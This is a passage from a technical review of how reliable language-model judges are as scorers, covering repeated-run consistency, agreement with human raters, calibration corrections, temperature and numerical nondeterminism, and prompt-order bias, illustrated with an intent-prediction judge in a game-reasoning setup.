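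In the example, Dₒ is 0.08 and Dₑ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so alpha is only 0.16. If the judge had marked half the predictions as right, Dₑ would be 0.5, and the same 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.84.

Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. With yes/no labels, every mismatch counts as 1. With numbers, researchers can use the squared difference, so a change from 0.85 to 0.90 adds almost nothing compared with a change from 0.1 to 0.9. Percentage agreement counts both as mismatches. Another version of alpha works for ordinal scales such as the four bands.

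### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, which came up earlier as a measure of agreement between people and models, can also compare repeated runs of one judge. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC for one reading = V(items) / (V(items) + V(runs) + V(noise))

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. V(items) is the variance between the items' long-run average scores, V(runs) captures whole runs that are stricter or more lenient than others, and V(noise) is everything else that changes from one reading to the next. If a researcher averages k readings of each item, the last two terms shrink:

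ICC for the mean of k readings = V(items) / (V(items) + (V(runs) + V(noise)) / k)

The intraclass correlation accounts for how widely the items' scores vary. An error of 0.1 is serious if all the predictions deserve scores between 0.7 and 0.9, but not if they are spread over the whole scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.9 if the items' own standard deviation is 0.3, but the same noise gives only 0.5 if the items' standard deviation is 0.1.

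### Three judges, three runs, three tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In the other, it compared two conversations with chatbots and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the alphas for both tasks. Its last three columns show how well the consistency labels matched human ones, measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

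| Judge | Alpha, consistency | Alpha, conversations | Single run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8 on either task. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

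In the remaining task, models rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B gave fairly consistent scores for coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent scores for fluency, even though the summaries were the same.

Majority votes matched the human labels better than single runs did, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weaker because the losses, 0.2 to 0.7 points, were no larger than the typical variation between single runs of the same judge.

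Putting five examples of each label in the prompt didn't improve repeatability. Qwen3-32B's alpha on the consistency labels went from 0.788 to 0.780. This result gives little reason to expect that adding scored pairs to the Strat-Reasoner prompt would make its scores steadier.

### More favourable results

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, had language models plan an asteroid-mining mission, a problem from the twelfth Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC 12). Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each plan against 26 true-or-false criteria, with one point for each. To test repeatability, they had it score 20 plans five times. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for a single reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.94 for the average of five.

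The higher figure, 0.94, follows from the lower one, 0.748, so it isn't separate evidence that the judge is reliable. If real differences make up 0.748 of the variance, averaging five readings shrinks the remaining 0.252 to about 0.05, and the share from real differences rises to 0.748 / 0.798, or 0.94. The higher figure applies only to researchers who run the judge five times. Del Campo and colleagues scored each plan once in their main experiment, and argued that this was enough because they averaged over 100 plans per model.

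Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration. They sampled 200 items per task and had the model score each one ten times on measures such as factual correctness. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

But these intervals describe averages over many items. The scores for a single item typically had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across the ten runs. If errors of 0.05 are independent, averaging them over 200 items gives an interval about 0.014 wide, so we would expect narrow intervals even from a judge that is moderately noisy on each item.

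*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, shows the same contrast. It used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to score three models' answers five times. Each model's average score varied by at most 0.0017, although 10% to 14% of its answers didn't get the same score in all five runs.

### Why the results differ

How closely a judge's scores match when it repeats a task depends heavily on both the judge and the task. On the same consistency labels, alpha was 0.33 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B's alpha fell to 0.56 when it compared conversations. A score summed over 26 separate criteria should also be steadier than one overall verdict, because some of the errors cancel out.

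The choice of statistic can matter just as much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models score pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which looks much worse than the MÖVE result. However, the answers were deliberately chosen to be good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and they differed so little in quality that even modest noise makes up a large share of the variance.

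The studies look more alike when the noise in a single score is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table includes an essay-grading experiment with 12 judges by Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*:

| Study | What the judges scored | Temperature | Standard deviation of repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalerci and colleagues | Summaries, answers and topics | 0 | 0.043–0.054 |
| Sunkavalli | School essays in Portuguese | 0.7 | 0.043 |
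| Yagubyan | Answers to varied questions | 1 | 0.067 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the scales and judges differ, but they suggest a typical error of around 0.05 in a single score, or a quarter of the width of the upper two bands in Strat-Reasoner. The intent judge could do better because it compares two short phrases, or worse because Qwen3-4B is smaller than most of these judges.

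An average error also hides differences between items. When Yagubyan's judges picked the better of two answers, each gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on at least eight of the 29 questions. On eight others, each departed from its own majority verdict in over 20% of trials. Intent scores would probably show a similar pattern, staying consistent for clear paraphrases and varying for guesses like "betting to win the pot", which fit several bands.

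### Sampling temperature

A language model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible next token and then picking one. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the pick. At temperature 1, the model picks tokens according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

Suppose a judge has written "0." and the next digit decides the score. To get the probabilities at temperature T, the program raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, this means squaring them:

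| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0 |

He et al. list a sampling temperature of 0.5 but don't say whether the judge uses it. Liang et al. used 0.7 for the models in their main experiments but don't say whether this includes the judge.

Sunkavalli measured the effect of temperature by having 11 of the judges score some of the essays at both 0.7 and 0. Depending on the judge, sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores. One judge gave the same score every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature made the judges more consistent and changed their average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

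Temperature 0 also discards information. In the invented example, the judge would always return 0.8, as it would if that score had a probability of 99%. Many readings at temperature 1 would average 0.785, which also reflects the other two scores. A researcher running an open model such as Qwen3-4B can calculate this average from the digit probabilities in a single run.

Repeated sampling may help more when the judge reasons before it answers, because its reasoning can differ between runs. The Strat-Reasoner judge is prompted to output its score directly, so the gains that Haldar and Hockenmaier found from majority votes may not apply to it.

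### Variation at temperature zero

Dalerci and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, but the scores still varied. OpenAI's service doesn't guarantee identical outputs even with these settings.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Yuan, Li and colleagues give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) that uses BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, the next number that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, and anything in between is rounded to the nearer of the two:

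- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because each small number is rounded away when it is added separately.

Rounding makes results vary only if the order of addition changes. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the order can depend on the size of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is often why users get different outputs. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests arrive at the same time.

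The resulting differences in probability are tiny, and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If a judge gives the digit 7 a probability of 45.1% and the digit 8 45.0%, a rounding difference can change the score by 0.1. If it gives 8 a probability of 99%, the score stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sampling above temperature 0, with significant numerical variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1.

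Yuan and colleagues measured how much outputs can vary at temperature 0 by running four models on mathematics and programming problems under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1.7 points for a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length. A long answer contains more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, and one different token can change the rest of the reasoning.

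The Strat-Reasoner judge's answer is less likely to change between runs because it is only a few tokens long. It can still change, because Strat-Reasoner uses BF16 in training and sends many requests to the model at once.

More precise number formats and better software can remove most of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, the variation in accuracy on those competition problems nearly disappeared for all four models. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some serving software has started using calculations whose results don't depend on the batch.

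Yagubyan's results at temperature 0 are harder to interpret. The share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to numerical effects. But the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If the repeat at temperature 0 did the same, the changes in order may have caused some of these differences.

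### How often noise reverses a ranking

To see how such noise affects a comparison, suppose two predictions have true scores of 0.75 and 0.70, where a true score is the average the judge would give over infinitely many readings. Each reading adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about twice the typical figure in the studies above.

The difference between two readings then has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. The judge ranks the predictions wrongly whenever this difference is negative, which happens about 36% of the time. If the judge reads each prediction five times and a program averages the scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.141 / √5 = 0.063, and the ranking is wrong about 21% of the time. Getting the error rate below 5% would take 22 readings of each prediction.

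If the noise were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the ranking would be wrong 24% of the time with one reading and 6% of the time with five.

The CoT score makes small differences in intent even harder to detect. If two turns differ only in their intent match, by the same 0.05, averaging the three matches reduces the difference to 0.017, while noise in all three still affects the score. With noise of 0.1 in each match, the worse turn gets the higher CoT score about 42% of the time.

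Comparisons between players are much safer if they cover many predictions. With 500 predictions per player, the noise in the difference between two players' averages would have a standard deviation of 0.006, so a true gap of 0.05 would be easy to detect. But averaging removes only errors that change from one reading to the next. Sunkavalli's essay judges, for example, were often consistent but scored far below the human graders.

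Testing the intent judge itself would take little compute. Researchers could have Qwen3-4B score 200 pairs of phrases from each game ten times each, under the settings used in training, and report the standard deviation for each pair along with alpha or the intraclass correlation. They could also count how often a pair moved from one band to another, which would show whether the vague notes and guesses are the ones with unstable scores.

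## Agreement with people and other judges, and calibration

Rerunning a judge can't reveal an error it makes every time. If Qwen3-4B always scores "betting to win the pot" 0.2 too high, researchers will notice only when they compare its scores with those from people or other judges.

### Six judges and one pair

The only published comparison of judges on intent predictions comes from He and colleagues. They asked six models how well the guess "Prevent opponent's diagonal" matches the note "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal":

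| Score | Judges that gave it |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Qwen3-32B |
| 0.95 | GPT-5 |
| 0.90 | Claude 4.5, Gemini 3.1 and the base model, Qwen3-4B |
| 0.85 | DeepSeek-v3.1 |

He and colleagues call the scores "highly consistent", which is true for this pair. The scores' standard deviation is 0.05, about as much as a single judge typically varies when it scores the same item repeatedly. The small base model gave the same score as two much larger models, which is modest evidence that it can recognise a plain paraphrase.

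The comparison doesn't show that any of the six models can recognise a bad prediction, because a judge that answered 0.9 to everything would have passed. He and colleagues mention scoring several representative pairs, but they print only this one, which is a good match. They also report no human score, so all six models could be too generous. Some people might give the prediction 0.8 because it leaves out the square.

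*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) shows that a high agreement rate can be misleading when there are few bad examples. Twelve people and two language models checked whether 130 readouts from a coding model were faithful. GPT-5 agreed with the people on 93.8% of them. But the people had accepted 122 of the 130, so a judge that accepted everything would also have reached 93.8%. GPT-5 caught only one of the eight readouts that people rejected, and its kappa was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the people only slightly more often, on 96.2% of the readouts, but it caught six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

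Researchers could easily make mismatched pairs for an intent judge by combining each guess with a note from a different turn. They could add harder cases by reversing the purpose in a note, for example from "block" to "build".

### Different thresholds for the same concept

Two judges can each be consistent and still disagree about what a word in their instructions means. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperate-or-defect game like the one in M3-Bench, and explain every move. Two other models, one Gemini and one Claude, then read about 3,195 of these explanations and coded whether each one modelled the opponent and how explicitly it mentioned the length of the game.

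| What the models coded | Same code | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the game | 84.0% | 0.75 |
| Opponent modelling | 86.6% | 0.60 |

Opponent modelling has the higher percentage but the lower kappa, because both models answered "yes" most of the time.

Payne and Alloui-Cros read a sample of the disagreements and found that Gemini answered "yes" only when an explanation gave an explicit hypothesis about what kind of player the opponent was, such as one that copies the other player's last move. Claude answered "yes" to any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had cooperated. Gemini therefore answered "yes" for 73.0% of the explanations and Claude for 85.5%. These percentages imply that Claude answered "yes" and Gemini "no" in about 97% of the disagreements, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions.

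Both definitions are reasonable, and the instructions didn't specify which to use. Running the two models more often wouldn't make them agree more. The intent rubric also doesn't specify what counts as the "main intent", so one judge could consistently give "betting to win the pot" 0.4 while another consistently gives it 0.7.

A task closer to judging predicted intent uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), GPT-4o and three engineers checked whether players' stated beliefs, desires and intentions were consistent with each other and with their decisions. The correlation between GPT-4o and the engineers was only 0.28. GPT-4o often relied on the player's final decision and accepted reasoning that the engineers rejected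 as incoherent.

The engineers didn't always agree with each other either. Their agreement, measured by AC1, which corrects for chance, was 0.77 and 0.75 when they checked decisions against reasoning, but only 0.26 and 0.38 when they checked reasoning against the beliefs assigned to the players. The intent judge's task is easier, since it compares two short notes and usually doesn't see the move. But the study suggests that a judge that does well on sentence similarity may not do equally well on statements about players' minds.

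### Leniency, compression and ties

A judge's scores can go wrong in several ways even if it understands which predictions are better. This invented example shows four guesses that people scored from 0.2 to 0.8:

| People | Lenient judge | Compressing judge | Judge with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

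The lenient judge adds 0.1 to every score but keeps the differences between scores the same. The compressing judge halves those differences, so a large improvement in a player's predictions looks small. Both judges' scores still correlate perfectly with people's scores. The judge with ties can't distinguish the two worst guesses from each other, or the two best.

Language-model judges are often lenient. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five recent judges were systematically more generous than human experts. The exception, GPT-5.4, had an average error of only −1.12% because its errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but its scores differed from the experts' by 10.21 percentage points on average.

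But some judges are strict rather than lenient, such as Sunkavalli's essay judges. Correcting for their strictness only made some adjacent judges swap places in the ranking of the judges, and chance could explain those swaps.

A judge can compress its scores and also be strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), individual human raters gave essays a level 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings. For each of five judges in the comparison, these levels made up at most 9.3% of scores on any of the six traits, such as grammar and cohesion.

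Miscalibration distorts absolute scores more than comparisons. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and agreed on 91.6% of them. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude still raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points, because DeepSeek tended to reject answers that a human accepted and Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. All the significant differences the study had found remained significant and kept their direction.

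A judge's ranking is safer to rely on than its estimate of how large a difference is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw code recovered from finished software with versions that a language model had tidied up. A human rater and a judge ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the raw and tidied versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores. Almost all of their disagreement was about the raw code. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which of them was right.

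For intent scores, this suggests that "player A predicts better than player B" is a safer claim than "player A's predictions are mostly accurate" or "player A is twice as far above the baseline as player B".

### How often judges give ties

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges scored one answer at a time, without a reference answer. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, but rejected answers also averaged between 7 and 8 with some judges.

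The authors report how often each judge gave the preferred answer a higher score, and how often it gave it at least an equal one. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
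| Qwen3 32B | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% |

A longer scale produced fewer ties but not always better judgments. For Qwen3 32B, ties fell by 23.5 points, while correct orderings rose by 12.7 points and wrong ones by 10.8, so the extra levels mostly replaced ties with guesses. The extra levels helped Llama 3 70B more.

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high scores to the lack of a reference, since most answers seem good when a judge reads them alone. The intent judge has the opponent's note, so it should spot bad guesses more easily, but it may still give many good guesses the same score. All six scores for the diagonal pair are multiples of 0.05, and three are exactly 0.90, which suggests that judges use far fewer values than the decimal scale allows.

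### Finer scores from the judge's probabilities

Girrbach and colleagues' main remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in the temperature example of the previous section. This can break ties between guesses with the same most likely score. The guess in that example had a most likely score of 0.8 and a weighted score of 0.785. If another guess had a 10% probability of scoring 0.7, a 60% probability of 0.8 and a 30% probability of 0.9, its most likely score would also be 0.8, but its weighted score would be 0.82.

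The researchers also asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Both methods usually matched or beat ordinary scores from 1 to 10 at picking the preferred answer, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The probability of "yes" was much worse at reproducing human and GPT-4 ratings on a scale, because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1. This makes it a poor choice for scoring predictions of intent, where partial understanding matters.

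Some judges' output probabilities were badly calibrated. For these judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, and it could still recover useful information about quality. But a probe needs training examples, and nobody has collected human scores for intent pairs.

Weighting helps with ties but not with leniency. If a judge puts most of its probability on scores that are too high, the weighted average will also be too high. Correcting this requires human ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts a technique from educational testing that matches the judge's distribution of scores to the human one. If 40% of the judge's scores are 0.9 or higher and 40% of human scores are 0.7 or higher, the technique converts the judge's 0.9 to 0.7, and it converts other scores the same way. This can undo both leniency and compression.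 But the conversion never reverses the order of two scores, so if a judge gives "betting to win the pot" a higher score than "bluffing with a weak card", the first will still have the higher score after conversion.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested whether two small open judges could both rank answers correctly and score them at the right level. The judges scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, with a description for each of five ranges (0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100). Unlike the bands in Strat-Reasoner, these ranges don't overlap. Nine people also scored every answer.

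| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.04 | 9.54 |
| Average distance from the human score, in points | 27.71 | 18.64 |

The judge that repeated its own scores more often was further from the human scores. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores, so the judges seem to share some errors. Checking one judge only against the other would have overstated its agreement with people.

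The nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain these results. That correlation is surprisingly high for ratings that include writing and reasoning, but it means people saw clear differences between the answers, and the judges mostly missed them.

The judges' correlations with people were 0.592 and 0.678 on factual questions but only 0.076 and 0.130 on reasoning questions. Intent matching doesn't fit neatly into either category, because recognising a paraphrase takes little reasoning but deciding whether "the newest card" means "the red 1" may take more.

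Both judges in Tiwari's study are small and old by current standards, and they graded without a reference answer. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model with 124 million parameters. The judges' low correlations therefore can't be used to estimate the Strat-Reasoner judge's, which could be much higher. Li and colleagues found far higher agreement on sentence similarity in their grading-scale study. But Tiwari's result shows that neither steady scores nor a rubric with clearly separated ranges is evidence of agreement with people.

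### When competent people disagree

All these comparisons assume that people can supply the right score. For some predictions, such as "betting to win the pot", careful readers may reasonably choose different scores.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. Researchers usually make each rater choose one option, take the most common choice as the right answer, and select the judge that agrees with it most often. This hides the difference between a rater who finds one option clearly right and one who finds two equally good. People and a judge may also seem to disagree when they consider the same bands acceptable, for example if people choose the higher band whenever they hesitate and the judge chooses the lower one.

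Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. In a case study on toxic comments, they measured how often five judges agreed with people on whether to allow or block a comment. In one scenario, the judge chosen by the usual method agreed with people 55% of the time, while the best available judge agreed 84% of the time.

The original raters had picked only one option, so for this scenario the researchers had to assume how often somebody who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The large gap appeared when the assumed rate was 30%. At 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge, and some of the alternatives did much worse. The case study shows that the choice of method can matter a lot, but not that the usual method is normally wrong.

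Experts disagreed in a study of Thai bar exam grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models score the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All of them received the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case. The rules give 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. "Betting to win the pot" poses a similar problem because it is true but omits the bluff.

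In the study's classification, 22 of the 26 models sided with the majority, three were in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33. No model consistently scored as that examiner did. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models studied most closely. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

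"Siding with the majority" is a slightly generous description, because it covers any average of 5 or more. The examiners gave one contested answer 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, and the three closely studied models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The models would look almost perfect when compared with the examiners' average, although each was at least one point away from every examiner.

High agreement among judges can mean that they all settle an open question the same way. To check the intent judge, researchers should ask people to mark every band they would accept for a pair, and should report contested pairs separately. A score of 0.5 or 0.7 for "betting to win the pot" would then count as right, but 0.1 would not.

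### Correcting an average with human scores

Researchers don't always need a better judge. If they want a player's average score and not a score for each prediction, they can measure the judge's error on a sample that people have also scored and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong labels, and the same calculation works for decimal scores:

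corrected average = judge's average on all predictions − average of (judge's score − human score) in the sample

In Tiwari's data, for example, LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23.04 points too high on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.30 to 25.72. If it gave a very large new set of similar answers an average score of 60, the corrected average would be 60 − 23.04 = 36.96, with an interval from about 34 to 40.

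The variance of the corrected average has two parts:

V(judge's scores) / n + V(judge's errors) / m

Here n is the number of predictions that only the judge scored, and m is the number that people scored too. A judge can easily score thousands of predictions, which makes the first part very small. The second part shrinks only if people score more predictions. Tiwari's interval is based on 300 answers, so halving its width would take about 1,200 answers.

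Subtracting 23.04 from every score corrects only the average error. The width of the interval implies that LLaMA-3-8B's errors had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a typical corrected score would still be off by roughly that much.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction for judges that label answers right or wrong. It depends on sensitivity, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In their example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. The judge then accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its reported share of right answers differs from the true share:

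| True share of right answers | Share the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The same judge looks lenient with a weak player and strict with a strong one, and the difference between them shrinks. To recover the true share, Lee and colleagues reverse the calculation:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 60% of answers as right, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5. People have to label a sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity, so these estimates are uncertain too. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 41% to 59%, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number of other answers.

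Lee and colleagues' method has an advantage when the labeled sample comes from a different player. Suppose people label a weak player's predictions and find that 25% are right, but the judge reports 45%, an average error of 20 points. If the judge correctly reports 75% for a stronger player, subtracting 20 points would wrongly lower that score to 55%. Lee and colleagues' formula still gives 75%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both players. These rates may differ if, for example, one player writes much vaguer guesses. The safest approach is to have people score a random sample from every player and every game in the comparison.

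Either correction makes the judge's average resemble that of whichever people scored the sample. Guerdan and colleagues point out that such methods carry over any problems in the human ratings. On the three contested bar-exam answers, the closely studied models averaged about 6 out of 10. Correcting them with the strict examiner's scores would lower that average to 1.3, while using either of the other two examiners' scores would raise it to about 7. Researchers correcting an intent judge should therefore decide how much credit a true but vague guess deserves before collecting human scores.

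## Sensitivity to wording, order and authorship

A correction based on human scores works only while the judge keeps making the same errors, and small changes to its input can alter those errors. An intent score should not change when a researcher reorders the bands or rewords the instructions, when a player words the same guess differently, or when the same two phrases come from different models. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from judges that graded essays, summaries, chatbot answers or long passages, so it shows what could go wrong with an intent judge but not how often it does.

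### The order and labels of the scores

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score responses from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. They then changed details of the prompt that have nothing to do with quality. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores changed on a collection of 2,780 responses called BiGGen Bench:

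| Judge | From 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of these changes were small. When the list ran from 5 to 1, the Qwen3-8B scores that changed moved by 1.15 points on average. But one point on this scale corresponds to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is wider than either of the upper two bands in Strat-Reasoner.

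The judge in Strat-Reasoner, Qwen3-4B, belongs to the same series as the least stable judge in the table and is half its size, which suggests that it may also be unstable. The comparison is imperfect, however. Li and colleagues' judges wrote feedback before each score, so a small difference early in the text could grow, whereas the intent judge outputs only a number. The percentages also include any changes that would have occurred if the judge had been given the same prompt twice, though these are probably few because the temperature was 0.

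Reversing the list changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. On another collection with human scores, the correlation fell from 0.504 to 0.489. Neither order is clearly better, so many individual scores depend on an arbitrary choice.

Li and colleagues also gave the judges a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the response a similar score. A reference scored 5 didn't have this effect, and it produced some of the best agreement with people. Adding the reference scored 5 changed between 35% and 49% of scores, but the original prompt had no reference answer, so these figures combine the effect of seeing a reference with the effect of its attached score.

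The intent prompt is close to the better arrangement. It doesn't give the opponent's note a score, but it puts an exact match in the top band, so the note is in effect an answer worth 1.0. Adding a single scored example from the middle of the scale could be risky. Li and colleagues began their study after they added one example of a 4-point response to a prompt and the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

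### Position bias and its remedies

Order matters partly because judges favour certain positions in a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat scoring with a rubric as a multiple-choice question in which the score descriptions are the options. They tested six open models on four collections of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. Each model scored every text ten times with the five descriptions in different orders, and every score appeared twice in each position. A judge unaffected by order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts.

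For the summaries, the judges chose the first and last places this often:

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model. Strat-Reasoner lists the bands from worst to best, so a judge with Gemma-3-27B's preference for the last position would be too generous, and one with GPT-OSS-20B's preference for the first would be too strict. It always uses this order, so its results can't show which position Qwen3-4B favors.

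Position bias can also change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over ten different orders and once by average score over ten readings in the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. It differed on 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, because order can still affect its scores for individual answers. Some of these differences probably come from ties, since ten readings in the same order are nearly identical at temperature 0 and several answers can share the top score until averaging over different orders separates them.

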